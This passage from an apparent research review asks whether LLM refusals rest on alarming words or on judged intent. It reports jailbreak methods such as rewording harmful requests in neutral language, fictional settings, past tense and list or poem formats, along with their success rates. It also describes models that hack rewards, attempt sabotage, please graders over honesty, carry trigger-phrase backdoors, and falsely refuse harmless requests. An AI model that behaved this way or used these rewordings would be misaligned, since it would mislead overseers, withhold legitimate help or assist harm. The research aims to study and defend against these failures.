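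A rule tied to surface cues should have affected only requests that resembled the training examples. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misalignment did not appear. What the model learned therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which is hard to explain with keywords.

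Later work found similar effects in reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites evidence that training on overt reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend, makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts. In one such experiment at Anthropic, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

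Good behavior can also generalize beyond its training. In 2026, OpenAI added a small fraction of training on traits such as honesty and fairness to an otherwise standard reinforcement learning mixture. Across more than 50 tests that differed from its training, the resulting model did better than an equally trained baseline on over 80%. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, got a similar result with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker results with two newer models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

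These results disprove the idea that narrow training can teach only narrow rules. They are weaker evidence that safety training teaches a concept of harm, because broad behavior can still depend on a surface cue. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the request contained a particular trigger phrase and secure code otherwise. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present.

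Every example in the original experiment had the same kind of output, so no cue could predict a difference between outputs. In the trigger experiment the outputs did differ, and the model learned the cue. Safety data always contain both requests to refuse and requests to answer, so they are more like the data in the trigger experiment, or the data from which LLaVA-1.5 learned to refuse requests beginning with "Share". A model could acquire a generally cautious character from safety training and still rely on a request's wording to decide when to be cautious.

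It is also hard to tell from a dataset what will spread. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced some unwanted habits of a version of Google's Gemini to its supervised training. For two of them, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of training prompts that seemed to be involved. Removing those prompts did not remove the habit, but having a different model write the answers to them did, so inspecting the prompts for cues would have been the wrong way to predict the model's behavior.

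### Pleasing the grader

Through reinforcement learning, a model may learn that some process scores its answers, work out what that process rewards, and supply it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. Both sides of the argument tend to assume instead that a model that understands a request will use that understanding as its developers intended.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. The program that paused Tetris to avoid losing hacked its reward with no concept of reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes the opposite case. A model reasons that it could cheat on a programming test but that a grader would probably catch it, so it solves the problem honestly. The model behaves as the developers wanted, but for the wrong reason.

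Because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model do the same thing whenever the grader rewards the right behavior, ordinary tests cannot tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed the two. The measure is the difference in how the two copies behave:

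grader gap = rate of a behavior when the grader wants it and the leadership does not − rate when the leadership wants it and the grader does not

The conflict between the two authorities matters because, if the documents had described only the grader, a model might have assumed that users and developers wanted the same thing and complied for their sake.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

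| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version became much more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. When it believed the grader wanted the task done, it behaved about as it had before reading any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

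Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding tests on harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional European law, though this increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little over the run.

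The method seems to measure what it should, with some exceptions. Models the researchers trained to please one authority mostly showed the largest gap in that authority's favor, though one trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That version's average gap on one aspect of style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the ordinary model.

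It is unclear how common reward-seeking is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find the effect when repeating the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research considers it far from certain that training will produce models with such motives. The o3 versions had also received no safety training, so their results show what reinforcement learning can teach but not how a finished assistant decides what to refuse.

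Still, pleasing the grader fits the definition of a shortcut, because it works throughout training, where the grader's judgment determines the reward, and fails when the grader is absent or mistaken. Unlike following a keyword rule, it requires a model to understand its situation quite well to guess what an unseen grader will reward, and o3 did more of it later in training. The case for surface cues and the reply are therefore both wrong to assume that models learn shortcuts only when they lack understanding.

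Adding exceptions to the training data, the usual remedy, may not work either. Exceptions can stop a model from relying on a surface cue, but they don't help if the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward on the exceptions too. More varied training might even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. A simpler toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis.

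As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 training updates are spread equally over 10 kinds of task. If a trick works on only one kind, 100 updates can reinforce it. With 100 kinds of task, only 10 can. In both cases, all 1,000 can reinforce a strategy that works on every task, such as reward-seeking. Honestly doing what the user wants also works on every task, so variety does not favor reward-seeking over the intended behavior. Reward-seeking gets its advantage from the grader's mistakes, because a reward-seeker scores well even where the grader is wrong.

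A rewording test would not find this kind of shortcut. A model that refused harmful requests because it expected a grader to approve could recognize such requests however they were worded, and refuse every time as long as it believed it was being graded.

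## Harmful requests reworded without alarming language

Rewording harmful requests in milder language should expose a model that depends on alarming words, though it may miss reward-seeking. Such a model should start answering the reworded requests, while a model that refuses because of what the requests are for should keep refusing. Many models probably respond to both wording and purpose, so the test should measure how much the refusal rate falls. The comparison is fair only if the milder request asks for the same thing and a careful reader can still tell that it is harmful.

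### The vocabulary of the standard test sets

Golchin and Wetter (*Intent Laundering*, 2026) first examined the most frequent words and short phrases in two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. After setting aside function words and ordinary instructions such as "write", they found that a large share of the rest had openly bad connotations. Some expressions, such as "steal", have bad connotations in any context. Others, such as "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught", sound suspicious only in a harmful request. Golchin and Wetter argue that real wrongdoers rarely use such incriminating language. That is plausible, but they did not compare the test sets with real wrongdoers' requests.

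AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates. By a standard measure of sentence similarity, more than 45% of its 520 requests were nearly identical to at least one other, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, with 16% at that threshold against 3.5% for the math problems. A model that refuses one request in a group of near-copies will probably refuse them all, so its score counts one success many times.

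### The effect of rewording

For the main experiment, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 replace the alarming expressions with neutral ones and move each request into an invented setting. Then they sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Grok 4, GPT-4o, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2. They repeated the experiment on StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the method, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average attack success rate across the ten models.

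| Test set | Requests | Original wording | After one rewording | After two to four more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% |

After one rewording, attacks succeeded at least 70.5% of the time against every model, with the lowest rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench. The last column is less relevant to surface cues, because GPT-5.1 had information about which of its earlier attempts had failed, and a search guided by failures can also find other kinds of weaknesses.

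Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models' refusals depended largely on alarming language. They add that the developers' private tests and safety training probably contain the same cues, since a method based only on public test sets worked on models from many companies. Their results show that these models would often help with disguised harmful requests, but it is less clear that they did so because the alarming words were missing.

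### Wording and setting changed together

Every reworded request replaced alarming words with neutral ones and moved the request from a real-world setting to an invented one. Golchin and Wetter did not test either change alone, so the rise of almost 84 points on AdvBench could have come from the words, the setting or the combination.

The setting of a request is evidence about intent. Suppose 90% of people who ask directly for help with a fraud mean to commit one, but only 5% of those who ask about the same fraud in a game do. A model that estimated intent perfectly would refuse the direct request and might well answer the one about the game. Golchin and Wetter also meant their rewordings to imply the harmful purpose instead of stating it. This is realistic, since a swindler would do the same, but it gives the model less evidence of intent.

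The same is true of some expressions they count as cues. Someone who asks how to do something "without getting caught" reveals a good deal about their purpose, so a model is not necessarily wrong to become less suspicious when the phrase is removed.

A model can still be careful without knowing who is asking. Practical instructions for a fraud are dangerous even if only 5 readers in 100 will use them. A model that judged the safety of its own answers, as OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages, could discuss the imaginary fraud while leaving out the details that would work in real life. The ten models mostly did not leave those details out. Their compliance is a safety failure under either explanation, but it could come from giving people too much benefit of the doubt rather than from a rule about words.

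### How far to trust the scores

GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, using different rules for the two versions. For an original request, it rated only how harmful the answer was. For a reworded request, it received a description of the original harmful purpose and separately rated how harmful the answer was in relation to that purpose and whether the details would be useful in the real world. An answer to a reworded request had to pass both ratings to count as a success.

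The extra rating makes the rule for reworded requests look stricter, but on average it excluded fewer than 2% of the unsafe answers on each test set. The description of the purpose could have led to more answers being counted as unsafe. For example, a judge may be more likely to call an answer about an imaginary fraud dangerous if the description shows that the question began as a request for help with a real one.

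Three human experts checked 100 of the answers. The judge's ratings matched the experts' majority rating on 90% of answers for safety and 94% for practicality, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on only 82% and 77%. These figures are less impressive if most of the answers were unsafe. For example, if 85 of the 100 answers were unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would have been right 85% of the time. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that one category was much more common than the other.

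The experts rated the answers, so their ratings don't establish whether the reworded requests kept their original meaning. Golchin and Wetter relied on the judge, GPT-5.1, for this and instructed it to rate an answer as safer if the rewording had lost the original purpose. GPT-5.1 also wrote the rewordings, so any systematic error in how it decides whether two requests mean the same thing would affect both steps.

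These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but they are unlikely to account for a rise of some 70 to 85 points. The results also call for caution because Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data services to AI developers and so stands to gain if people lose confidence in free public test sets. In addition, the models date from before late 2026, and most reasoned little or not at all before answering. Kimi K2, for example, is older than the Kimi K3.1 Pro that Arena tested as an agent. Training on reasoning made a large difference to the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, so Golchin and Wetter's results may not apply to current models that reason at length.

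### Harmless formatting

Surface cues other than alarming words could also affect refusal. Harmless instructions often specify a format, such as a list, and a model could come to associate such wording with requests it should answer. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. They split each request into its formatting words and its subject, so "create a list of healthy snacks" would become "create a list of" and "healthy snacks". They then tested 36 models on the full requests and on the subjects alone.

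The attack success rate was higher for the full request in 32 of the 36 models. The effect did not depend noticeably on a model's size or release date, and two other judges gave similar results. But the subject alone is often just a phrase that doesn't ask for anything, which may account for some of the difference. A model given only "healthy snacks" may reply with a definition or ask what the user wants, and the same would happen with a harmful subject. A smaller experiment added six styles to 50 harmful subjects and found that every style raised the rate, but it has the same limitation.

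The fine-tuning experiments of Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare responses to the same requests before and after training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless requests for lists made it answer harmful requests for lists much more often, and fine-tuning on harmless requests for poems had the same effect on harmful requests for poems. Attack success also rose for other styles, as it often does after fine-tuning, but most sharply when the styles matched. Adding harmless requests without the style to the training data largely removed the extra rise.

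Adding safety examples helped most when they shared the style of the other training data. In one experiment, training on 10,000 harmless poem requests raised Llama's attack success rate on harmful poem requests by 39.4 points. With safety examples in a mixture of styles, the rate rose by 16.6 points. With 50 safety examples that also asked for poems, it fell by 1.5 points. This is good evidence that a model can learn to treat a harmless style as a reason to comply, and that safety examples in the same style can correct this. The training was deliberately narrow, though, so the experiment does not show how much general assistants rely on style.

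### A change of tense

Changing a request's grammar can also have a large effect. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that changing the tense of harmful requests raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 1% to 88% within 20 attempts. More than a year later, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) still measured a rate of 84.4%.

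The success of past-tense rewording suggests that the models were not following a simple rule about alarming words. Changing the tense leaves most of the alarming nouns in place, so a model that reacted only to those nouns would have kept refusing. More likely, the models treated the reworded requests as questions about history. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that changing the verbs mechanically works much less well than rephrasing the whole request, which fits this explanation. A model that answers any question that sounds historical may still be using a shortcut, but it would be responding to the type of question it appears to be asked. Alarming words may still have had some influence, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion had less success with harassment and sexual content, where they suspect that conspicuous vocabulary was enough to trigger a refusal.

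Further training removed the weakness but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data in which 5% of the examples were refusals of such reworded requests, the attack success rate on new harmful subjects fell from 74% to zero. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics rose from 3% to 22%, so the model had evidently become more cautious in general, as well as learning to recognize harmful requests in another tense.

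### Changing the words and keeping the setting

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, came closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. They studied eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, most of them recent. For each harmful request, they used the model's activations to find the word that pushed it most strongly toward refusal, usually the word that named the harm. Another model then suggested replacements with the same meaning but no association with harm. The rest of the request, including its setting, stayed the same.

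Replacing this one word lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, depending on the model. Some decrease might occur by chance, because the model had already refused most of the requests and refusal could hardly have risen. But when Zhang and colleagues tried the same procedure on harmless requests, replacing a word that barely affected the activations lowered refusal by only 1 to 5 points. This suggests that the alarming word itself matters.

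The effect on safety was much smaller. Harmfulness scores from the guard model GuardReasoner rose by at most 0.04. Models may often have stopped refusing without giving dangerous help, perhaps by answering in general terms. Counting only refusals would have overstated the effect on safety.

The method worked for only 64% of the harmful requests, because a quarter contained a word with no harmless synonym and the remaining 11% failed other checks. Language models, not people, judged whether the replacements kept the meaning. Some replacements may have made the request itself less harmful, in which case part of the drop in refusals would be appropriate.

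Zhang and colleagues also did the reverse and added alarming words. They took 321 harmful requests that the model Qwen3.5-4B sometimes answered, and inserted a single unrelated word with a harmful association into each. Placing the word at the end of a request raised refusal by about 30 points. The increase was similar (33 points) in cases where the model could, in a separate conversation, identify the word as out of place. A model that recognized the original requests as harmful should have refused them without the extra word.

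*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar experiment on child safety. It used requests that seem harmless but call for care because a child is involved, such as requests for entertainment recommendations. Adding one word associated with harm made most of the six tested models behave more safely. This suggests that the models had partly failed to account for the need for care when the wording didn't indicate it.

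An added word can change what a request means, and *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* acknowledges this weakness, which affects both results. When Qwen3.5-4B refused harmless requests after a similar insertion, it treated the new word as part of what the user wanted in 98.6% of its refusals. It had misinterpreted the request, and may then have applied a sensible rule to the wrong meaning.

### A test with four groups

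In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) sorted existing requests into four groups instead of rewriting them. The groups were harmful and harmless requests, each with and without words from a fixed list of alarming terms. Kwon chose the list and the labels before looking at any results. All the harmful requests came from AdvBench, so the two harmful groups were similar in style.

Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of the harmful requests, both with and without alarming words. A model that refuses everything cannot show a small effect of wording, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. It refused 66% of the requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. If each group again had 120 requests, the 7-point difference could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 6 points.

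These results are evidence against a rule that depends only on the listed words, but the models may still rely on other cues. AdvBench requests tend to follow the same few patterns, so one without any of the listed words may still look like a typical harmful request. The models are also tiny by current standards, and Kwon detected refusals by searching for stock phrases.

Kwon found that vocabulary had almost no effect on whether models refused harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues found a moderate effect. Golchin and Wetter, who changed both the words and the setting, found an enormous increase in harmful answers. These sizes are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and measures, and because Golchin and Wetter replaced many expressions where Zhang and colleagues replaced one. But the two experiments that kept the setting fixed give no reason to attribute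 all of Golchin and Wetter's increase to vocabulary. Alarming words are probably one influence on refusal in many models, but not the only one.

### How to isolate the cue

A better experiment would combine Kwon's four groups with deliberate rewriting. The writers would start from one subject and produce all four versions, as in this example about fraud:

| | Alarming wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
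| Harmful request | help to swindle a pensioner out of her savings | help to persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings for an investment that does not exist |
| Harmless request | an explanation of how swindlers rob pensioners, for a talk at a care home | help to explain a real savings account to a pensioner |

All four would have the same real-world setting, length and format. Two differences then summarize the results:

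wording effect = average refusal of alarming requests − average refusal of neutral requests

intent effect = average refusal of harmful requests − average refusal of harmless requests

A model that refused based only on alarming words would have a wording effect of 100 points and an intent effect of zero, and a model that judged intent perfectly would have the reverse. Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of harmful requests both with and without alarming words, 59% of harmless requests with alarming words and 8% of those without. Averaging the groups gives a wording effect of 79.5 − 54 = 25.5 points and an intent effect of 100 − 33.5 = 66.5 points. The whole wording effect comes from false refusals, so researchers should also report the four rates separately. The wording effect is probably overestimated, because Kwon took the two harmless groups from different datasets.

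The researchers could measure the effect of fiction by also writing all four versions in an invented setting. They could then compare the eight groups to see whether Golchin and Wetter's result came mainly from the words, the setting or both. Xiao and colleagues similarly recommend testing the effect of formatting by scoring the harmful subject alone and in various styles separately.

People would have to check that the two harmful versions of a request mean the same thing. Readers who had seen only one version could judge what the sender is asking for, why they probably want it, and how much harm a full answer could do. If readers rate the two versions differently, the pair does not isolate the effect of wording. Their answers would also serve as a baseline for the model, as human volunteers' answers did for HANS. If people cannot tell that a neutrally worded request is harmful, a model's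 failure to refuse it is weak evidence of a shortcut.

Matching harmful and harmless requests closely is harder than it looks. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs requests with similar sentence structures, and it includes a series about money that runs from household budgeting to laundering. This controls for format but not for vocabulary, the most important cue. The harmful versions still contain words like "embezzle", so a model could tell many of the pairs apart by those words alone.

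Researchers also need matched harmless requests to check whether the model can do the task at all. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that use tools, the models completed only 82.8% of the harmless tasks. A test with only harmful tasks would have counted some of the models' inability to do the tasks as safety. *Lumen-bench* does not treat its pairs as a test of intent, because a task can still have a suspicious purpose after one harmful detail is removed.

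As a further control, writers could replace an equal number of unimportant words in each request to see how much editing alone changes the model's behavior. The judge should come from a different developer than the model that helps rewrite the requests. It should apply the same rule to every answer, without being shown which version of the request produced it, and rate harm separately from whether the model refused.

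Even this design could not cover the quarter of harmful requests in which Zhang and colleagues found no harmless synonym for the alarming word, because removing the word would also change what the person is asking for. The word is part of the meaning of these requests, so no rewording test can separate a model's reliance on the word from its reliance on the meaning.

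## Harmless requests that contain alarming language

If a model complies with a harmful request after someone has reworded it twenty times, the model may have followed a poor rule, or the repeated attempts may have found a weak spot. Harmless requests avoid this ambiguity because nobody is trying to get past the model. However, test writers pick harmless requests that they expect models to refuse, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter false refusals.

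### Pairs that differ by a few words

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote XSTest's 250 harmless prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble a dangerous one. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, while others ask about violence in a video game or a grim historical event. The researchers then made 200 harmful prompts by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) became one about killing a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both prompts alike.

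The first results are now history, since all the models date from 2023:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused: fully / partly | Harmful prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% / 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% / 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% / 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% / 9.2% | 87.5% |
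| GPT-4 | 6.4% / 2% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety data, but Meta had not published the data, so they could not check.

Llama 2's answers to figures of speech fit this explanation well. With its original system prompt, it partly refused 17 of the 25 prompts. Asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time, so it evidently interpreted the phrase correctly. Its answers about safe settings fit less well. It fully refused 24 of those 25 prompts, although its replies mostly showed that it had recognized the setting. In one, it declined to explain how to kill someone "whether in a video game or in real life", which looks more like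 an overly broad rule about violence than a misread word.

### A larger and harder set

XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts in *OR-Bench*. They had a model with few safety restrictions write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then turn every request into five that were meant to sound harmful but be safe. Three other models voted on whether these were safe, which left 80,000. The researchers then selected about 1,000 that several leading models had refused and added 600 harmful requests as a check.

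Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts properly but refused 37.7% of those in OR-Bench's hard subset. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of that subset, and GPT-4o refused 6.7%. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The same trade-off appears across versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. False refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% in the first version to 12.7% in the last, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful requests.

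The hard subset may include harmful prompts, because choosing prompts that models refuse also selects prompts that deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the generated prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be too. That would be some 1,450 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard subset, and models would tend to refuse those prompts, which would place them in the subset. The true number is probably lower, since they put the initial share below 10%. Still, some of the prompts are debatable, such as one asking for "legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered", which might be a request for help hiding assets in a divorce.

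The selection also makes later models look better. Llama 3.1 70B refused only 3.0% of the hard subset, but its responses probably weren't used to select the prompts, whereas some of the older models were tested on prompts they had already wrongly refused during selection.

### Models of 2026

False refusals are now rare in some leading assistants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a rate of 0.06% on its standard harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also responded safely to slightly fewer harmful requests, 97.84% compared with 99.27%. Nearly all of that difference came from requests about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, where it failed to respond safely more than a quarter of the time.

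Coding assistants face a harder version of the problem, since security work and computer crime share a vocabulary. Anthropic ran 122 coding prompts ten times each on four models, without the extra safeguards that its products may have:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |
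| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |

Sonnet 5 refused the most malicious requests and completed the fewest legitimate ones, so the old trade-off remains. But there were so few prompts that one or two of them could account for a gap of a point or two in the first column.

Models that take spoken input do much worse. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of harmless requests that sounded harmful and that MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%.

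In December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The score is a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. The index combines five tests, including a version of OR-Bench, and compares harmful and harmless requests that concern the same type of harm (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

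A combined score can hide how often a model refuses harmless requests. Suppose the score were a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on refusing harmful requests and 30% on answering harmless ones. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 93.3, and one that refused 91% and answered 99% would score 93.4. The first model might well be reacting to alarming words, but only the separate rates would reveal this. The index also leaves out topics where the right response is a matter of judgment, so it covers few of the cases where a refusal is hardest to classify.

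Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the assistant. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where such a classifier may block a request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that its classifiers will block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic chose this deliberately, and these blocks don't show what the assistant learned in safety training.

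### Training without the stock refusal

A typical safety example pairs a harmful request with a stock refusal, such as an apology and a statement that the assistant cannot help, followed by a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock refusal from the reason to find out which one causes false refusals.

They fine-tuned pretrained models that had no safety training, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. A larger model edited the answers to the harmful requests into several versions, keeping the requests the same and the wording as close as possible. Some versions kept both the refusal and the reason, and others kept only one of them. In another version, the reason always named the requested act, for instance by first saying that counterfeiting money is illegal.

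Kim and Kim then tested the models on two sets of openly harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful (the safe prompts in XSTest, and OKTest). The false refusals below include partial refusals and overly cautious answers.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B: false refusals | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: false refusals |
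|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 2% / 2% | 61% / 59% | 1% / 0% | 51% / 45% |
| Refusal only | 3% / 2% | 52% / 56% | 5% / 1% | 44% / 47% |
| Reason only | 2% / 6% | 29% / 40% | 4% / 6% | 25% / 23% |
| Reason only, naming the act | 4% / 5% | 20% / 28% | 6% / 8% | 17% / 15% |

Dropping the stock refusal cut false refusals by about a third to a half, and naming the act cut them further, but the models also answered a few more harmful requests. A model that had merely become more permissive might still refuse openly harmful requests, because they are easy to recognize. But on four harder benchmarks that include jailbreaks, the models trained on reasons alone gave harmful answers about as often as those trained on both the reasons and the stock refusal (20% against 21% for Llama, 15% against 16% for Mistral). They therefore seem to have become better at telling harmful requests from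 harmless ones.

A likely explanation is that a model writes its answer from left to right. If every answer to a harmful request opens with the same words, the model only has to predict whether a request gets that opening, and a word like "shoot" predicts that quite well. If the answer instead opens with a reason for refusing, such as one about counterfeiting, its first words depend on what the request is about. Moving the refusal to the end of the answer reduced Llama's false refusals on XSTest from 61% to 40%, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

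A polite stock opening also raises false refusals. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama's false refusals rose from 29% to 56% on XSTest and from 40% to 54% on OKTest. Using 15 different refusals instead of one lowered the rate to 45% on both tests, still above the rates for reasons alone, so repetition accounts for part of the problem.

The most direct evidence of a link between particular words and a stock refusal phrase comes from an experiment with five keywords: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Kim and Kim trained five versions of Llama on the same 256 harmful requests, about 51 for each keyword. In each version's training data, the stock phrase appeared only in responses to requests containing one of the keywords, and the other responses gave only reasons for refusing. They then tested every version on 50 harmless requests per keyword.

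| Keyword in the harmless requests | Answered by the version trained to refuse on that word | Average for the other four versions |
|---|---|---|
| drug | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 72% | 88.5% |

Each version did worst on its own keyword, by 11 points on average. A general increase in caution would have affected all five words. The effects for "kill" and "money" are only about three requests each, but all five effects are in the same direction. The experiment shows that a model can learn to give a stock refusal in response to a particular word, even when the word is harmless in context.

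These models were small and had very little safety training, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial assistants, though the pattern might, because it also appeared without any safety training. Kim and Kim put two sample answers to harmful requests in the prompt of a pretrained Llama, and removing the stock refusals from those answers reduced false refusals on XSTest from 48% to 19%.

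### Caution or a cue

A false refusal can also be a sensible decision. Suppose a model puts the probability that a request is harmful at p, that answering a harmful request does damage H, and that answering a harmless one brings benefit B. It should refuse when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p > B / (B + H)

If answering a harmful request does 99 times as much damage as answering a harmless one does good, the model should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%, and nearly all of its refusals near that threshold will be of harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues accept some false refusals as a reasonable tradeoff for safety. For instance, refusing violent requests set in fiction might prevent an easy jailbreak.

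This defense suits some requests better than others. OpenAI's example, a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, could come from an event organizer or a bomb-maker. Killing a Python process endangers nobody, so a model that refuses to help with it has either misinterpreted the request or isn't assessing risk at all.

Extra context should help separate the two explanations, because a cautious model should refuse less often when the context shows that a request is innocent. In *AOR-Bench*, adding a written description of the background lowered every model's average false refusal rate, but the description may have made the audio easier to understand or made the alarming words a smaller part of the input. By contrast, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that invoking legal authority made small models refuse harmless criminal law requests more often,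 and it cites a similar result for explicit authorization in cybersecurity. These results count against the caution explanation, though the added refusals could still reflect caution, since a user who volunteers credentials may be lying.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) examined the probabilities that models give to their next words and found that when a model falsely refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are still among its likely candidates. Changing how the model chooses among these candidates, without further training, reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average over five datasets, while refusals of harmful ones rose by 0.13%. If the models had already been using the information they had as well as possible, reducing false refusals should have increased compliance with harmful requests.

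Models can also refuse requests that are plainly harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* started with a Llama 3 model that rarely refused anything and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals and about 22,000 general instructions paired with answers. The model then refused 95.75% of a set of school math problems. When the researchers replaced the general instructions with 248 harmless requests that kept the innocent parts of the harmful ones, it refused only 0.99% of the problems, but the success rates of harmful requests on three benchmarks rose from 0–1.4% to 2–8%. Math problems contain neither a likely threat nor alarming words, so the model trained on general instructions had learned something cruder than either explanation suggests.

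A better test would hold the risk constant. Researchers could ask people, and separately the model, how likely each request is to come from someone with harmful intentions and how much damage an answer could do. The people's estimates are essential because an alarming word could bias the model's estimates as easily as its refusals. If caution explains the refusals, the model should refuse requests with the same estimates equally often, whatever their wording, and more often as the possible damage rises. If the model follows a cue, it will refuse alarmingly worded requests more often at the same level of risk. Researchers could also add either a fact that settles the sender's purpose or an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to see whether the model responds to the information or merely to a longer prompt.

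### What a lower false refusal rate shows

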